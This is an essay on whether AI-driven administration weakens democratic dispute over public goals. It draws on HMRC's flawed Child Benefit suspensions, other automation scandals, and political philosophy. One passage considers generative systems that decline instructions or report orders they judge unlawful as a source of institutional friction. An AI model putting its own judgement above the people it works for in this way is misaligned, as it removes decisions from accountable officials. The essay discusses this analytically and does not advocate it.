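# Does administration by AI weaken the political disputes that keep public goals legitimate?

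## How an administrative system gets its goal, and how public goals get revised

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make, or largely determine, an official decision, such as whether a family keeps a benefit, which taxpayer an inspector visits, or where a police patrol goes. It is older than artificial intelligence. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from an inquiry into AI, defines the term broadly to include software that makes the decision itself, makes an interim assessment, recommends an outcome, guides an official through the facts and the law, or does part of the fact-finding.

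Someone has to give administrative software a goal, and its stated goal is the one written in a law, policy or specification. In a democracy, stated goals are provisional because citizens, officials, courts and legislators argue about them and sometimes change them. Contestation is open dispute of this kind, by people able to change the result. Many theorists hold that an authority needs contestation to have legitimacy, meaning the right to decide, as distinct from public acceptance.

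Software that faithfully serves a stated goal could weaken the disputes through which people revise that goal. An agency could use it to pay every claim correctly under the rules and still leave people with fewer ways to question whether the rules are good. Software could also strengthen these disputes, because a programmer has to spell out a rule to put it into code, and critics can attack a rule more easily once they can read it.

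In 2023 Simon Pilbrow took a five-day holiday in Vienna with his wife and two children, flying both ways through Heathrow. Two years later HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wrote to him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reported his case. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending for Parliament, found in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants between August and October 2025. By April 2026, it found, HMRC had confirmed 59% of them as eligible and 38% as ineligible.

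### From the statute to the letter

The chain starts with a law. Broadly, a person can claim Child Benefit if they are responsible for a child and are present and ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom, with exceptions for people such as crown servants posted abroad. Parliament already made a choice of values when it tied the money to residence rather than to nationality or past taxes. Applying the phrase "ordinarily resident" also takes judgement.

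The administrative system then gets a target. HMRC put overpayments of Child Benefit from fraud and error at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2.0% of spending, and the head of the National Audit Office qualified his audit opinion on HMRC's accounts because of them. Some of the overpayments went to people who had moved abroad without telling HMRC. After a pilot in 2024, HMRC projected that pursuing these cases would save a gross £366 million over five years and return about £14 for every £1 spent. The Treasury and Cabinet Office usually expect at least £3. HMRC's full aim was to limit losses while getting the right payment to the right person at the right time. The return on investment measures only the first part of that aim, because it counts money wrongly paid to emigrants but not the months in which an eligible family goes without payment.

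HMRC could have asked all 6.9 million claimant families to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. Its decision to put a heavier burden on a few people instead of a light one on everybody may well be right, but it is a judgement about fairness.

Officials cannot observe residence directly, so they needed a measurable proxy for it. HMRC used Home Office travel records, drawn mainly from the passenger details that airlines send before a flight. These records show only an intention to travel. Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* reports that she too received a letter two years later. The matching also covered only flights, so a person who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and over the land border appeared to have emigrated. The Home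 Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish residence.

The Home Office also applied a threshold, passing on claimants whose records showed an absence of 12 weeks or more. The usual limit for keeping the benefit while abroad is eight weeks, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. The match covered the previous 12 months in the pilot but the previous five years in the rollout. HMRC told the National Audit Office that nobody had planned this change, and it found out only after the letters had started to go out.

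A further choice was what to do with a flagged claim. HMRC suspended payment at once and asked questions afterwards, and it took the pilot's high hit rate as support for doing so. Simple arithmetic shows what that reasoning leaves out. Let *p* be the share of flagged claims that are ineligible, *a* the harm of suspending an eligible family, and *b* the harm of continuing to pay an ineligible one. Suspending every flagged claim does less harm than leaving them all alone when

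*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, or equivalently *a*/*b* < *p*/(1 − *p*).

In the pilot, 61% of suspended claims proved ineligible, so the policy made sense to anyone who thought a wrongful suspension was up to about 1.6 times as bad as a missed overpayment. In the rollout, that limit fell to about 0.64 among the cases HMRC had settled. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because HMRC later let people confirm eligibility by telephone and some ineligible claimants may have been wrongly cleared. The data show how often suspended claims were ineligible, but not how bad each kind of error is. The calculation also leaves out the option HMRC adopted in March 2026, of asking claimants first and suspending payments later.

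Finally, the letter to claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area was 14 pages long and contained 73 questions, whereas the pilot form had 14 questions. Claimants had a month to answer, and HMRC ended the payments of those who did not. HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families.

As a further safeguard, the pilot checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain. HMRC dropped this check from the start of the process because experienced staff were not available and temporary staff could not do it reliably. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff made that decision at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the scheme. HMRC did not tell the cross-government board that approved the data sharing, and the board's remit did not cover how HMRC later used the data.

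Hatipoğlu, in *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*, argues that politics remains in such decisions when algorithms are used, but moves into targets, categories, thresholds and proxies, where citizens encounter it as a technical result. The Child Benefit case supports this. It is weaker support for blaming the algorithm, since staff made two of the most damaging decisions in a workshop, and an office working entirely on paper could have made them just as quietly.

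### Formulas, scores and generative systems

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension. By the definition above, it did, or came close. In the rollout, HMRC's early checks removed only 5% of the Home Office's matches, so a match largely determined who lost their money.

The match was a fixed formula, a rule that a person writes and software applies identically to everyone. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued welfare debts based on averaged income, also used a formula. Anyone with the rule and the data can redo the calculation.

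To build a predictive score, developers take past cases, pick an outcome to predict (say, that an investigator found an overpayment) and have software adjust a model until its predictions match that outcome as closely as possible. The quantity the software minimizes or maximizes is the objective function, the technical form of the stated goal. A formula has no objective function in this strict sense. Choosing the outcome is much of the political decision in a score, because records of past fraud show only what investigators found where they happened to look. Somebody also has to set the threshold above which a score leads to action. Hatipoğlu recounts that in Britain a Department for Work and Pensions algorithm flagged about 200,000 housing benefit claims for review, and two-thirds of the high-risk referrals turned out to be legitimate.

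Generative systems produce text, and agents built on them take actions such as filling in a form or sending a message. A company trains these systems, and an agency then usually gives them their goal in ordinary written instructions. The agency therefore never writes the objective function, and may not know it. Jie Lu, a professor who gave evidence to the Australian inquiry, pointed out that a generative model can also give different answers to the same input, which makes a decision harder to reconstruct for an appeal.

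The best-documented scandals mostly involve formulas and scores, such as the algorithm that estimated grades for British pupils who could not sit exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Lessons from these cases apply to generative systems only where the cause was something both kinds of system share, such as a bad proxy or a shifted burden of proof.

### Disputes over a case, a rule and a goal

People can challenge the decision in a particular case, a rule, or a goal. Pilbrow disputes the decision in his case when he says that he lives in Staines. Someone who says HMRC should check payroll records before it stops anyone's money is disputing a rule. Someone disputing a goal would question whether Child Benefit should depend on residence, or how much hardship a government may cause to recover £366 million. Contestability is the degree to which people can challenge and change any of these, and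 it can be high for cases and low for goals within the same programme.

Elections and legislation change goals most directly, but they are slow, and a voter cannot vote on Child Benefit alone. Courts can overturn a decision or strike down a rule, but they rarely choose a new goal. Appeals and complaints mostly settle individual cases, and they are more widely useful when somebody counts them and finds a pattern. No such pattern appeared in the Child Benefit case, where HMRC noted no rise in complaints about the benefit as a whole and, by April 2026, had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. The warning came from telephone calls, which rose on a weekly basis from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September to 19% in early November.

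Officials are also a channel, because they have discretion, the freedom to judge how a rule applies to the person in front of them. Some also have an override, the power to replace a system's output with a different decision. They can also tell their superiors when a rule isn't working as intended. The payroll check relied on this kind of judgement, which was lost because of a shortage of experienced staff, not because of the software.

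Public consultation, where it happens, can raise objections before a system starts, while press coverage and protest tend to come afterwards. Reporters and MPs took up HMRC's child benefit suspensions from mid-October 2025, and the chair of the Commons Treasury Committee called the dropped check a "costly error", as the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports. HMRC's chief executive apologised. Within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, HMRC had stopped opening new enquiries and brought back a simplified payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments. When it restarted enquiries in March 2026, it gave people a month to reply before any suspension, used a much shorter form, and added ferry and rail records.

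All of that changed the rules but not the goal, since HMRC still expects broadly the same savings over time. The unchanged goal is poor evidence that anything had suppressed a dispute over it, because most people may agree that a family that has emigrated should not receive the benefit.

Critics can also mistake one level for another. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, discuss an American health agency's use of software to flag grant applications that conflict with the administration's policies. They observe that the objection is largely to the policy, since agencies ought to comply with executive orders. That distinction is useful, but the software could be a problem even if the order were a good one. An official reading applications one at a time might interpret the order narrowly, or warn that it was affecting projects nobody had in mind. Software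 that screens every application could remove those opportunities.

### How widely governments use these systems

US federal agencies must publish annual lists of their AI uses, which the White House Office of Management and Budget combines in its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. The combined list of April 2026 has 3,611 entries, and agencies had piloted or deployed 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the list grew 69% in a year and fivefold since 2023.

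Some of that growth comes from changes in what agencies list. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 entries to 425 largely because it began listing research projects. About 9% of the entries are retired systems. But the count also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial products in consolidated form, so a chatbot used by thousands of employees need not have its own entry.

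The 445 entries that agencies labelled "high-impact" matter most for contestation. The label applies when AI output is the principal basis for a decision; the previous administration's test also covered systems that "significantly influence" a decision. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information on managing risk. An agency that reasoned, as HMRC did, that staff make the actual decision might well leave a system like the Child Benefit match unlabelled.

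Other countries count different things. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports over 400 systems in 42 institutions, from early research to full deployment. Britain had published 125 records of algorithmic tools by April 2026, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2025) reported that the tax administration had no algorithms in the register's high-risk category and 84 in the next category down. None of these totals shows how many people are affected. An entry may be a laboratory experiment, and a simple matching rule that stops payments to 23,794 families may not qualify as AI.

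### What would count as erosion

A wrong decision is not in itself erosion, and neither is a goal that survives criticism. Silence is ambiguous, because people may be content, or unaware that software was involved, or worn out. Evidence for the worry would have to show something more specific, compared with how the same programme ran under human staff or with a similar programme that did not automate:

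- people who object to a rule or a goal reach someone able to change it less often, or only after more people have suffered harm;
- objections to a rule or a goal get treated as a string of individual errors, which the agency corrects one by one while the rule stands;
- officials, legislators and reporters can no longer find out which proxy or threshold produced a decision, or who chose it;
- people affected stop appealing, voting or writing to their representatives although they are still dissatisfied.

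Opposite findings would count against the claim, for example if automation exposed a rule that officials had quietly applied for years and a legislature then changed it. The cause also matters, because a minister's savings target or a staff shortage can produce every item on the list without any software.

The Child Benefit case gives mixed results on these tests. HMRC did not notice that its match covered five years, and it could not tell the auditors how many people had received the long form. But once callers, reporters and MPs objected, the rules changed within weeks. Nobody has measured, for comparison, how long a similar mistake lasted when HMRC picked its cases without the travel data.

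## Philosophical arguments that serving a stated goal crowds out dispute, and the replies

Suppose HMRC's travel records had been perfect, so that every family whose Child Benefit it stopped really had emigrated. Reporters would have found no wronged families to interview, and MPs would have had no error to complain about. Several philosophers, political scientists and lawyers think that even software this accurate can harm a democracy, but they disagree about how. Some worry that citizens will stop looking for better goals, and others that people in power will meet less resistance.

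Most of these arguments rely on a factual claim about how officials or citizens behave, often in a premise that their defenders discuss only briefly. If that claim is wrong, the argument doesn't support its conclusion, even if the rest of the reasoning is sound.

### Optimisation and the search for goals

The political scientists König and Wenzelburger (2026), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, argue against handing political decisions to algorithms. In outline, they reason as follows:

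1. To optimise anything, software needs a standard of success that somebody has fixed in advance.
2. In a pluralist society, citizens disagree about what counts as a good result, and nobody has the authority to declare one view correct.
3. Democratic politics is how citizens find out what their common goals should be, and how they later change them.
4. Software that optimises therefore cannot do the work of democratic politics. A government that used it to set goals would be putting somebody's earlier answer in place of the search.

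A bank can train a model to predict defaults because it knows which past borrowers repaid. Programmers call such known outcomes the ground truth. There is no comparable record of which past abortion laws were right, and more data would not produce one, because people who disagree about abortion disagree about what the problem is. König and Wenzelburger think something similar holds, to a lesser degree, for goals nearly everyone shares. Most people want less crime, but predictive policing may reduce crime by restricting civil liberties, and that loss is hard to quantify. Citizens also change their minds about what success is. Views of gender roles changed over the last century because people came to interpret their society differently, whereas a model learns by fitting past data more closely.

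The philosopher Innerarity (2025), in *Governance of Algorithms*, gives the example of a system that assigns pupils to schools in New York City. The software can satisfy as many family preferences as possible, aim for a balanced social mix in each school, or combine the two, but somebody has to decide how much weight each aim gets.

These arguments seem right, but they do not show that software weakens political dispute. An algorithm cannot choose between family preferences and social mix, but a city that uses one may argue about that choice as much as a city that does not. A statute also fixes a goal until legislators amend it. König and Wenzelburger themselves accept automated decision-making in administration if the political process has already produced a clear and stable goal and similar decisions recur often. Their examples include a US Food and Drug Administration pilot that searches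 reports of harmful drug effects, and Danish municipalities that predict where elderly residents will need help.

Their requirement that decisions recur reflects the machine learning of 2020, when they wrote. Generative systems handle unfamiliar cases much better, so that requirement now rules out less. Better models do not remove the requirement of a settled goal, because no model has the authority to decide how much social mix is worth to New York.

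The line between politics and administration is harder to defend. König and Wenzelburger concede that officials who put a goal into software must still decide exactly what to optimise and what performance is acceptable, and that an issue nobody disputes today may become political again. The uproar over Child Benefit, for example, was about how HMRC enforced the residence rule, not the rule itself, so administration can evidently be a subject of political dispute too. Concluding from this that administration by AI weakens political dispute requires one more premise, that people become less able or less willing to reopen a goal when software serves it well.

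Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who died in 2026, gave a reason to think that serving a stated goal can crowd out dispute. In the 1960s he criticised two accounts of how expertise relates to politics. On the decisionist account, political values are preferences that nobody can be argued out of, so leaders choose between them or add them up. On the technocratic account, growth, stability and security are objective necessities, and leaders earn their legitimacy by following expert advice on how to achieve them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that technocracy defines these goals in a way that removes from debate which kind of growth or security people want, and why. Habermas preferred a third, pragmatic model, in which politicians and scientists work out solutions together and neither side dominates.

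Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, looked for these models in practice using a written survey of alcohol-prevention policy in the Swiss cantons. Cantons where administrators dominated and had strong ties to scientists did best overall on policy design and on the services they delivered. A technocrat would welcome this result, but the survey scored every canton on the same measures of quality, so it cannot test Habermas's objection, which was about who decides what a good policy is.

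There is also some reason to doubt that technical methods push politics out. König and Wenzelburger describe how political actors interfered with the information on a data dashboard for Milan to make the city look good for Expo 2015. This is a poor example of evidence-based policy, but the politicians had clearly not deferred to the experts.

Innerarity sees the danger in what he calls the ideology of optimisation, the belief that nobody needs to discuss a government's objectives if it achieves them effectively. People may not hold this belief, and it is at least as plausible that administration by AI encourages dispute about objectives. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms force designers to be specific about trade-offs that human decision-makers can leave vague. A school official who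 balances family preferences against social mix by feel may not know what weights he is using, but a programmer has to write them down, and a parent who sees them can demand different ones. An auditor can also run the same application through the software twice, changing only the applicant's surname, which is difficult to do with an official who remembers the first application. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises the work of Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who also defend a qualified role for algorithms and set out conditions under which agencies can use machine learning and still give reasons for their decisions and allow review.

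The explicitness reply is a strong answer to the claim that automation must hide political choices, but it depends on disclosure. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron 2021) describes a benefits system in Colorado that applied more than 900 rules without the public consultation that American law normally requires for new rules. Some of them broke state law, and one made staff ask applicants whether they were beggars. Programmers had written down all of these rules, but that did not help the applicants. The reply is also weaker for generative systems, because the agency usually does not set the objective function. An auditor can still test such a system with altered applications, but there may be no number for the parent to dispute.

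Habermas hoped that argument could bring people to a new understanding of their own values. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe is much less hopeful. On her "agonistic" view, political conflict is permanent and every consensus excludes somebody, so a healthy democracy lets people keep opposing one another as adversaries without becoming enemies. The two views differ on whether consultation is enough. Suppose New York asked every parent about the school algorithm and encoded whatever compromise they reached. A follower of Habermas might be content with that if the discussion was a good one. Mouffe would expect the losers to want to reopen the dispute, and would look for a place where they could do so.

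LaCroix (2026) reaches a similar position in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, which is about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. LaCroix argues that a system may be transparent and perform almost perfectly while serving one group and harming another, and therefore asks whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what is lost as a result.

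Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, gives a reason to protect contestation that holds even if no one finds better goals. He is a republican in the philosophical sense, which means he understands political liberty as non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, someone who lives at another person's mercy is unfree, even if that person is kind. Elections do not remove the danger, because a majority can use them to oppress a minority. Pettit therefore wants institutions through which citizens can contest even decisions that have strong majority support, according to Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014). In *On the People's Terms*, he concludes that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share equally in controlling those in power. White (2014) suggests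 that republican theories may offer a way to balance the deliberative and agonistic views of democracy.

Pettit gives the clearest philosophical objection to a perfect version of HMRC's match. Even if the match never made a mistake, it would dominate claimants if nobody could challenge it. This objection does not favour human clerks, because claimants may have more control over a published rule they have a right to challenge than over a caseworker whose goodwill they depend on.

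### Officials who object and delay

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, does defend the clerks, in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Liberal states restrain power partly through friction, because an order has to pass through people who can argue with it, delay it or refuse it.
2. This restraint is valuable even when the order comes from an elected government, which may be hasty or tyrannical.
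3. Software carries out its instructions without arguing.
4. A government that replaces officials with obedient software therefore loses a restraint on its power, even if the software is fair, accurate and transparent.

Livermore thinks a liberal state partly depends on agents departing from the wishes of the principals who give them orders, which economists usually treat as a problem. He uses "algocracy" for algorithms that support genuinely human institutions, and "algoarchy" for a state that has eliminated the places where people resist. Putting a human in the loop does not prevent algoarchy if the humans are isolated workers clicking "approve" in cubicles. Better engineering does not help either, because the better the algorithms become, the harder it is to resist using them everywhere.

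Some of this restraint comes from the lowest ranks. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that front-line officials in effect make policy by the judgements they make when time and money are short. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, compare his account with that of the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. Lipsky holds that officials need discretion because nobody can write instructions for every case, while Zacka thinks the benefit comes from the variety of their moral outlooks. Strict and sympathetic officials correct each other's excesses and sometimes question an instruction or blow the whistle.

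The difference between Lipsky and Zacka matters more as AI improves. If officials need discretion only because rules cannot anticipate every case, a capable enough system could supply it. A generative model can already read an unusual letter and suggest what the people who wrote the rule would probably have wanted. But if discretion is valuable because officials differ in how they use it, having a single model handle every claim removes that benefit, however sensible the model is. Schmitz and Bryson think this could leave bureaucracies much less able to resist extreme policies, including ones that arrive through legitimate channels. They do not think the loss is inevitable, and they support AI that makes an agency's work easier to trace while named people remain responsible for it.

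Livermore's claim that software never argues is also less true than it was, because a generative system, unlike a formula, can decline an instruction or attach a warning to it. Developers could build one that reports any order it classifies as unlawful. Such reporting would create some friction, although whoever controlled the system could switch it off in every office at once.

An older objection to Livermore, unrelated to technology, is that officials who stall policies they dislike are making decisions that belong to elected politicians, because voters can remove a minister but not a caseworker. The sociologist Max Weber wanted civil servants to carry out orders as if they agreed with them. Schmitz and Bryson also cite Habermas for the view that agencies are legitimate only to the extent that the public can trust them to pursue the legislature's goals. The habits of delay that slow down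 a persecution can also slow down a civil rights law.

Livermore discusses Albania's announced plan to end corruption in public procurement by having an AI avatar choose the winners of all its supplier contracts, which are worth more than a billion dollars a year. He grants that this use may be defensible, but worries that it would also stop officials from directing contracts to emerging communities, which can help bring those communities into the political system. A losing bidder may not see how that practice differs from corruption, and it is unclear who authorised officials to distinguish the two.

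Open objection differs from quiet obstruction. An official who writes to the minister that a rule is hurting people in hospital informs elected politicians and leaves the decision with them, whereas one who deliberately loses the file takes the decision away from them. Only the letter counts as contestation, and the democratic objection does not apply to it. Livermore's argument is somewhat weaker if it covers only letters, since a determined government can read them and carry on. But an agency could then meet his concern while keeping automation, by employing people to review the software's decisions and complain about the rules.

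Officials' discretion can also harm people. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, reports an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation can protect minorities, because it limits the role of officials' intuitions and of biases they may not know they have. Zarsky suggests that some of the unease about automated profiling comes from a privileged majority, who could rely on human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher does not endorse the argument, since programmers can build prejudice into code, deliberately or not. But Zarsky's point is a serious problem for anyone who pictures front-line staff as defenders of the weak, because any discretion left to sympathetic caseworkers is also left to biased ones.

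Governments can also get rid of objections from officials without software. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) discusses this ruling alongside an executive programme of cutting staff and reclassifying career officials so that the government can dismiss them at will. Officials who fear for their jobs may almost never object. If an American agency automates in the same years and hears fewer objections from inside, it will be hard to tell whether automation or job insecurity was the cause.

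### Expertise, reasons and compliance checks

Livermore assumes that officials hold some power of their own. Calo and Citron ask why they should. The usual American answer is that Congress cannot master every technical subject or keep up with events, so it delegates power to agencies that have expertise and can adapt. On this account, an agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand gives up the reason it was given power.

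Their leading example is Arkansas, where in 2016 the Department of Human Services replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that decided how much care disabled residents would receive. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and a federal court ordered the department to stop using it.

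Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think that Calo and Citron confuse legitimacy with something else. Knowing a great deal about home care does not entitle anybody to govern it, any more than being fair or efficient does. A theory of legitimacy has to explain why this person may hold power over that one. Abiri puts a related distinction in terms of alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, whereas legitimacy concerns by what right somebody sets them. (Abiri means by legitimacy what the governed believe, and Stone and Mittelstadt warn against relying on that, since the public can be wrong.)

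Calo and Citron could answer that Congress granted agencies their power on the condition that they have expertise, so an agency that gives up its expertise has broken the terms. Even so, Arkansas is a poor guide to software that faithfully serves a stated goal. An algorithm that cuts an amputee's care on the grounds that he has no foot problems serves no one's goal, except possibly that of saving money. The objection would mostly not apply to an agency that understood its software and could change it quickly, and Calo and Citron welcome technology on those terms.

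Danaher's argument applies to software that works. He uses "algocracy" more broadly than Livermore does, and without disapproval, for any system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. His model is the philosopher David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. The argument itself is short:

1. Legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand.
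2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the concern with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The method is efficient and staff understand its purpose, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks it would be wrong to govern citizens this way. He argues that a taxpayer should not have to accept an audit merely because the system is good at finding tax evaders, and should be able to examine the factors behind the selection. Trade secrets often prevent this, as do models that even their programmers cannot fully interpret.

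This worry applies much more to predictive scores and generative systems than to fixed formulas, which may be easier to follow than the habits of the officials they replaced. Danaher also sees strong reasons to keep algorithms rather than dismantle them. For example, understaffed tax agencies can use them to find evasion that people would miss, which helps fund public services. He considers four ways to preserve human participation, from human review of the algorithms to the outlandish idea of merging people with machines, but doubts that any of them would be enough by itself.

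Caputo disputes the claim that more reliance on algorithms must mean less understanding. Government was already hard to understand. Modern problems require expert agencies, whose work courts and voters cannot follow, and American law has added layers of procedure in response that are also hard to follow. Changing one number in the American standard for fine-particle air pollution took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page preamble, though the statute calls for a "concise general statement". Caputo thinks judges, legislators and citizens could use AI to question such records with little effort and find the assumptions behind a decision.

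Under Caputo's proposal, each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, testing and versions of every AI system it uses in a decision. The agency would have to go through a new public procedure whenever an update to a system amounted to a change in the rule. Courts would then defer to agencies based on whether they had audited their AI properly, rather than on their expertise.

The scheme has no track record. It does address Danaher's concern directly, because a citizen with a good AI model could probably learn more about the air-quality standard in an evening than most people would from reading the 200 pages. It does less for participation. Caputo describes comprehensible government as a precondition for accountability, not accountability itself, and a person who fully understands why an agency refused her claim may still have nobody to take it up with.

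Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that relying on records and audits can help a later government with worse intentions. To use AI lawfully, a government adds compliance checks, such as thresholds, required reasons and logs, which must be stable and consistent for auditors to rely on them. The later government inherits these checks and, because they are stable, can learn what passes. It can then weaken the limits on its power through steps that each look lawful. In an ordinary bureaucracy, it would have to persuade many officials to go along, and any of them might refuse or leak.

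Peterson supports this with a formal model but no data. In the model, standardising the checks reduces risk at first because it exposes blatant abuses. Each further round exposes fewer of them and makes the checks easier to learn, so beyond some point more standardisation can raise the risk. This reversal happens only if the benefits tail off, as the model assumes, and if the same reforms make the checks both more visible to outsiders and more predictable to insiders. Better auditing on its own always helps in the model, as do quick remedies for people the government has harmed and a separation between the staff who run the checks and those who act on the results. Peterson does not want governments to give up on auditing, and a model alone would not justify doing so. But the model gives some reason to think that Caputo's dossiers would work best in an agency that still employs a few of Livermore's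 difficult officials.

### An example with invented numbers

Numbers make it easier to see how much of this turns on facts. All those in this example are invented.

A legislature creates a heating grant for households that cannot afford to keep warm. The rule gives the grant to anyone whose income last year was below a limit. The grants office receives 10,000 claims a year. In 300 of them, the claimant earned too much last year but has since lost a job and cannot pay for heating. Nobody thought of these people when writing the rule, which excludes them.

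Caseworkers bend the rule and pay the grant in 120 of the 300 hardship cases. In 60 of those 120, they also tell the policy staff, who can propose a change to the rule. They refuse the other 180 claimants, nine of whom (5%) appeal. Caseworkers also make ordinary mistakes in 194 (2%) of the remaining 9,700 claims. In total, 9,686 decisions follow the rule, and the policy staff learn of 69 hardship cases, assuming that every appeal reaches them.

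The office then installs software that applies the rule exactly in all 10,000 decisions. The software refuses all 300 hardship claims, and 5% of those claimants appeal, so the policy staff learn of 15 cases. Fidelity to the stated goal has risen from 96.9% to 100%, while information about the fault in the rule has fallen by more than three-quarters.

| Who decides | Decisions that follow the rule | Hardship claims refused | Hardship cases the policy staff hear about |
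|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers who report half of their exceptions | 9,686 | 180 | 69 |
| Caseworkers who make the same exceptions quietly | 9,686 | 180 | 9 |
| Software | 10,000 | 300 | 15 |
| Software that also flags a quarter of the hardship cases | 10,000 | 300 | 75 to 90 |

Suppose the policy staff get the rule changed once they have heard of 50 cases. With caseworkers who report, this takes just under nine months, and about 130 people in hardship go without the grant in the meantime. With the software, it takes three years and four months, and 1,000 people go without.

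The software still makes none of the caseworkers' 194 mistakes. Even judged by the purpose of the grant, it decides 9,700 claims correctly in a year, against their 9,626. It also avoids the favouritism that can arise when caseworkers make exceptions. If half of the 300 people in hardship speak the caseworkers' language fluently, and they receive 90 of the 120 exceptions, then a fluent speaker has a 60% chance of getting help and anyone else has a 20% chance. The software's drawback is almost entirely in what the office fails to learn. Once the rule covers people who have just lost their jobs, the same caseworkers decide about 9,800 claims correctly, more than software that applies the old rule without error.

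Whether the office learns less depends on two quantities. Let *H* be the number of hardship cases and *k* the share in which caseworkers bend the rule. Let *r* be the share of those exceptions that they report, and *s* the share of refused claimants whose appeals reach the policy staff. The policy staff hear about *H* × [*k* × *r* + (1 − *k*) × *s*] cases from an office with caseworkers and *H* × *s* from an office with software. The difference is

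*H* × *k* × (*r* − *s*).

The policy staff therefore learn less with the software only if *r* is greater than *s*, that is, if caseworkers report their exceptions more often than refused claimants make themselves heard. In the example, *r* is 50% and *s* is 5%. But caseworkers who break a rule have a reason to keep quiet about it. If they report nothing, the policy staff hear about nine cases, fewer than with the software, because the exceptions caseworkers make out of kindness hide the fault in the rule.

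The example also assumes that somebody notices what the appeals have in common. Since the software applied the rule correctly, a tribunal might dismiss all 15 appeals and tell no one, in which case *s* is zero and the policy staff hear nothing. But the office could also use a generative system to read claimants' letters and flag hardship that the rule does not cover. Even if it caught only a quarter of the 300 cases, the policy staff would hear about more of them than the caseworkers reported. This would require a space for explanations on the claim form and somebody at the office who wants to know about the hardship.

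### What argument alone cannot settle

Argument cannot determine the values of *r* and *s*, because they depend on whether staff get into trouble for reporting exceptions, how much effort an appeal takes, and whether anyone counts the reports and appeals. The values probably differ a lot between a tax office and a police force, and an agency that automates may change them unintentionally.

Philosophical argument also cannot establish what happens to a dispute when front-line officials no longer handle it. The dispute may move to the meeting where a council approves the software, as Kleinberg and his co-authors give some reason to expect. Or it may die out because citizens assume that an efficient system has settled the matter, as Innerarity fears. Livermore's case depends on how often officials' resistance has stopped an abuse and how often it has blocked a reform that voters wanted. Earlier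 attempts to govern by technical methods provide some of the evidence on both questions.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if all the facts were known. A person who cares most about equal treatment might accept 1,000 refusals over three years to end favours for fluent speakers. Pettit would presumably object to the software if the people who were refused had no way to force the office to reconsider its rule, even in a year when the rule harmed nobody. Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends on both good results and good procedures, but he does not say how much of one would make up for a loss of the other.

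## Historical evidence from earlier plans for government by technical method

Reformers were planning to replace political argument with technical method more than a century before anyone had a computer. Their plans provide some evidence of what happens to a dispute when experts or machines take over the disputed decision, though none involved AI and several barely got started. The useful questions about each plan are what goal its designers fixed, who chose that goal, which disputes they hoped to end, and what became of those disputes.

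### Two plans that never governed anyone

In 1819 Henri de Saint-Simon, a French nobleman who had lived through the Revolution, asked his readers to imagine that France had suddenly lost its three thousand best scientists, artists and producers. He thought the nation would become a body without a soul. He then asked them to imagine it losing the royal family, the ministers, the judges and the ten thousand richest landowners instead. He thought this would sadden the French, because they were kind, but would not harm the state. Prosecutors took him to court, and he was acquitted.

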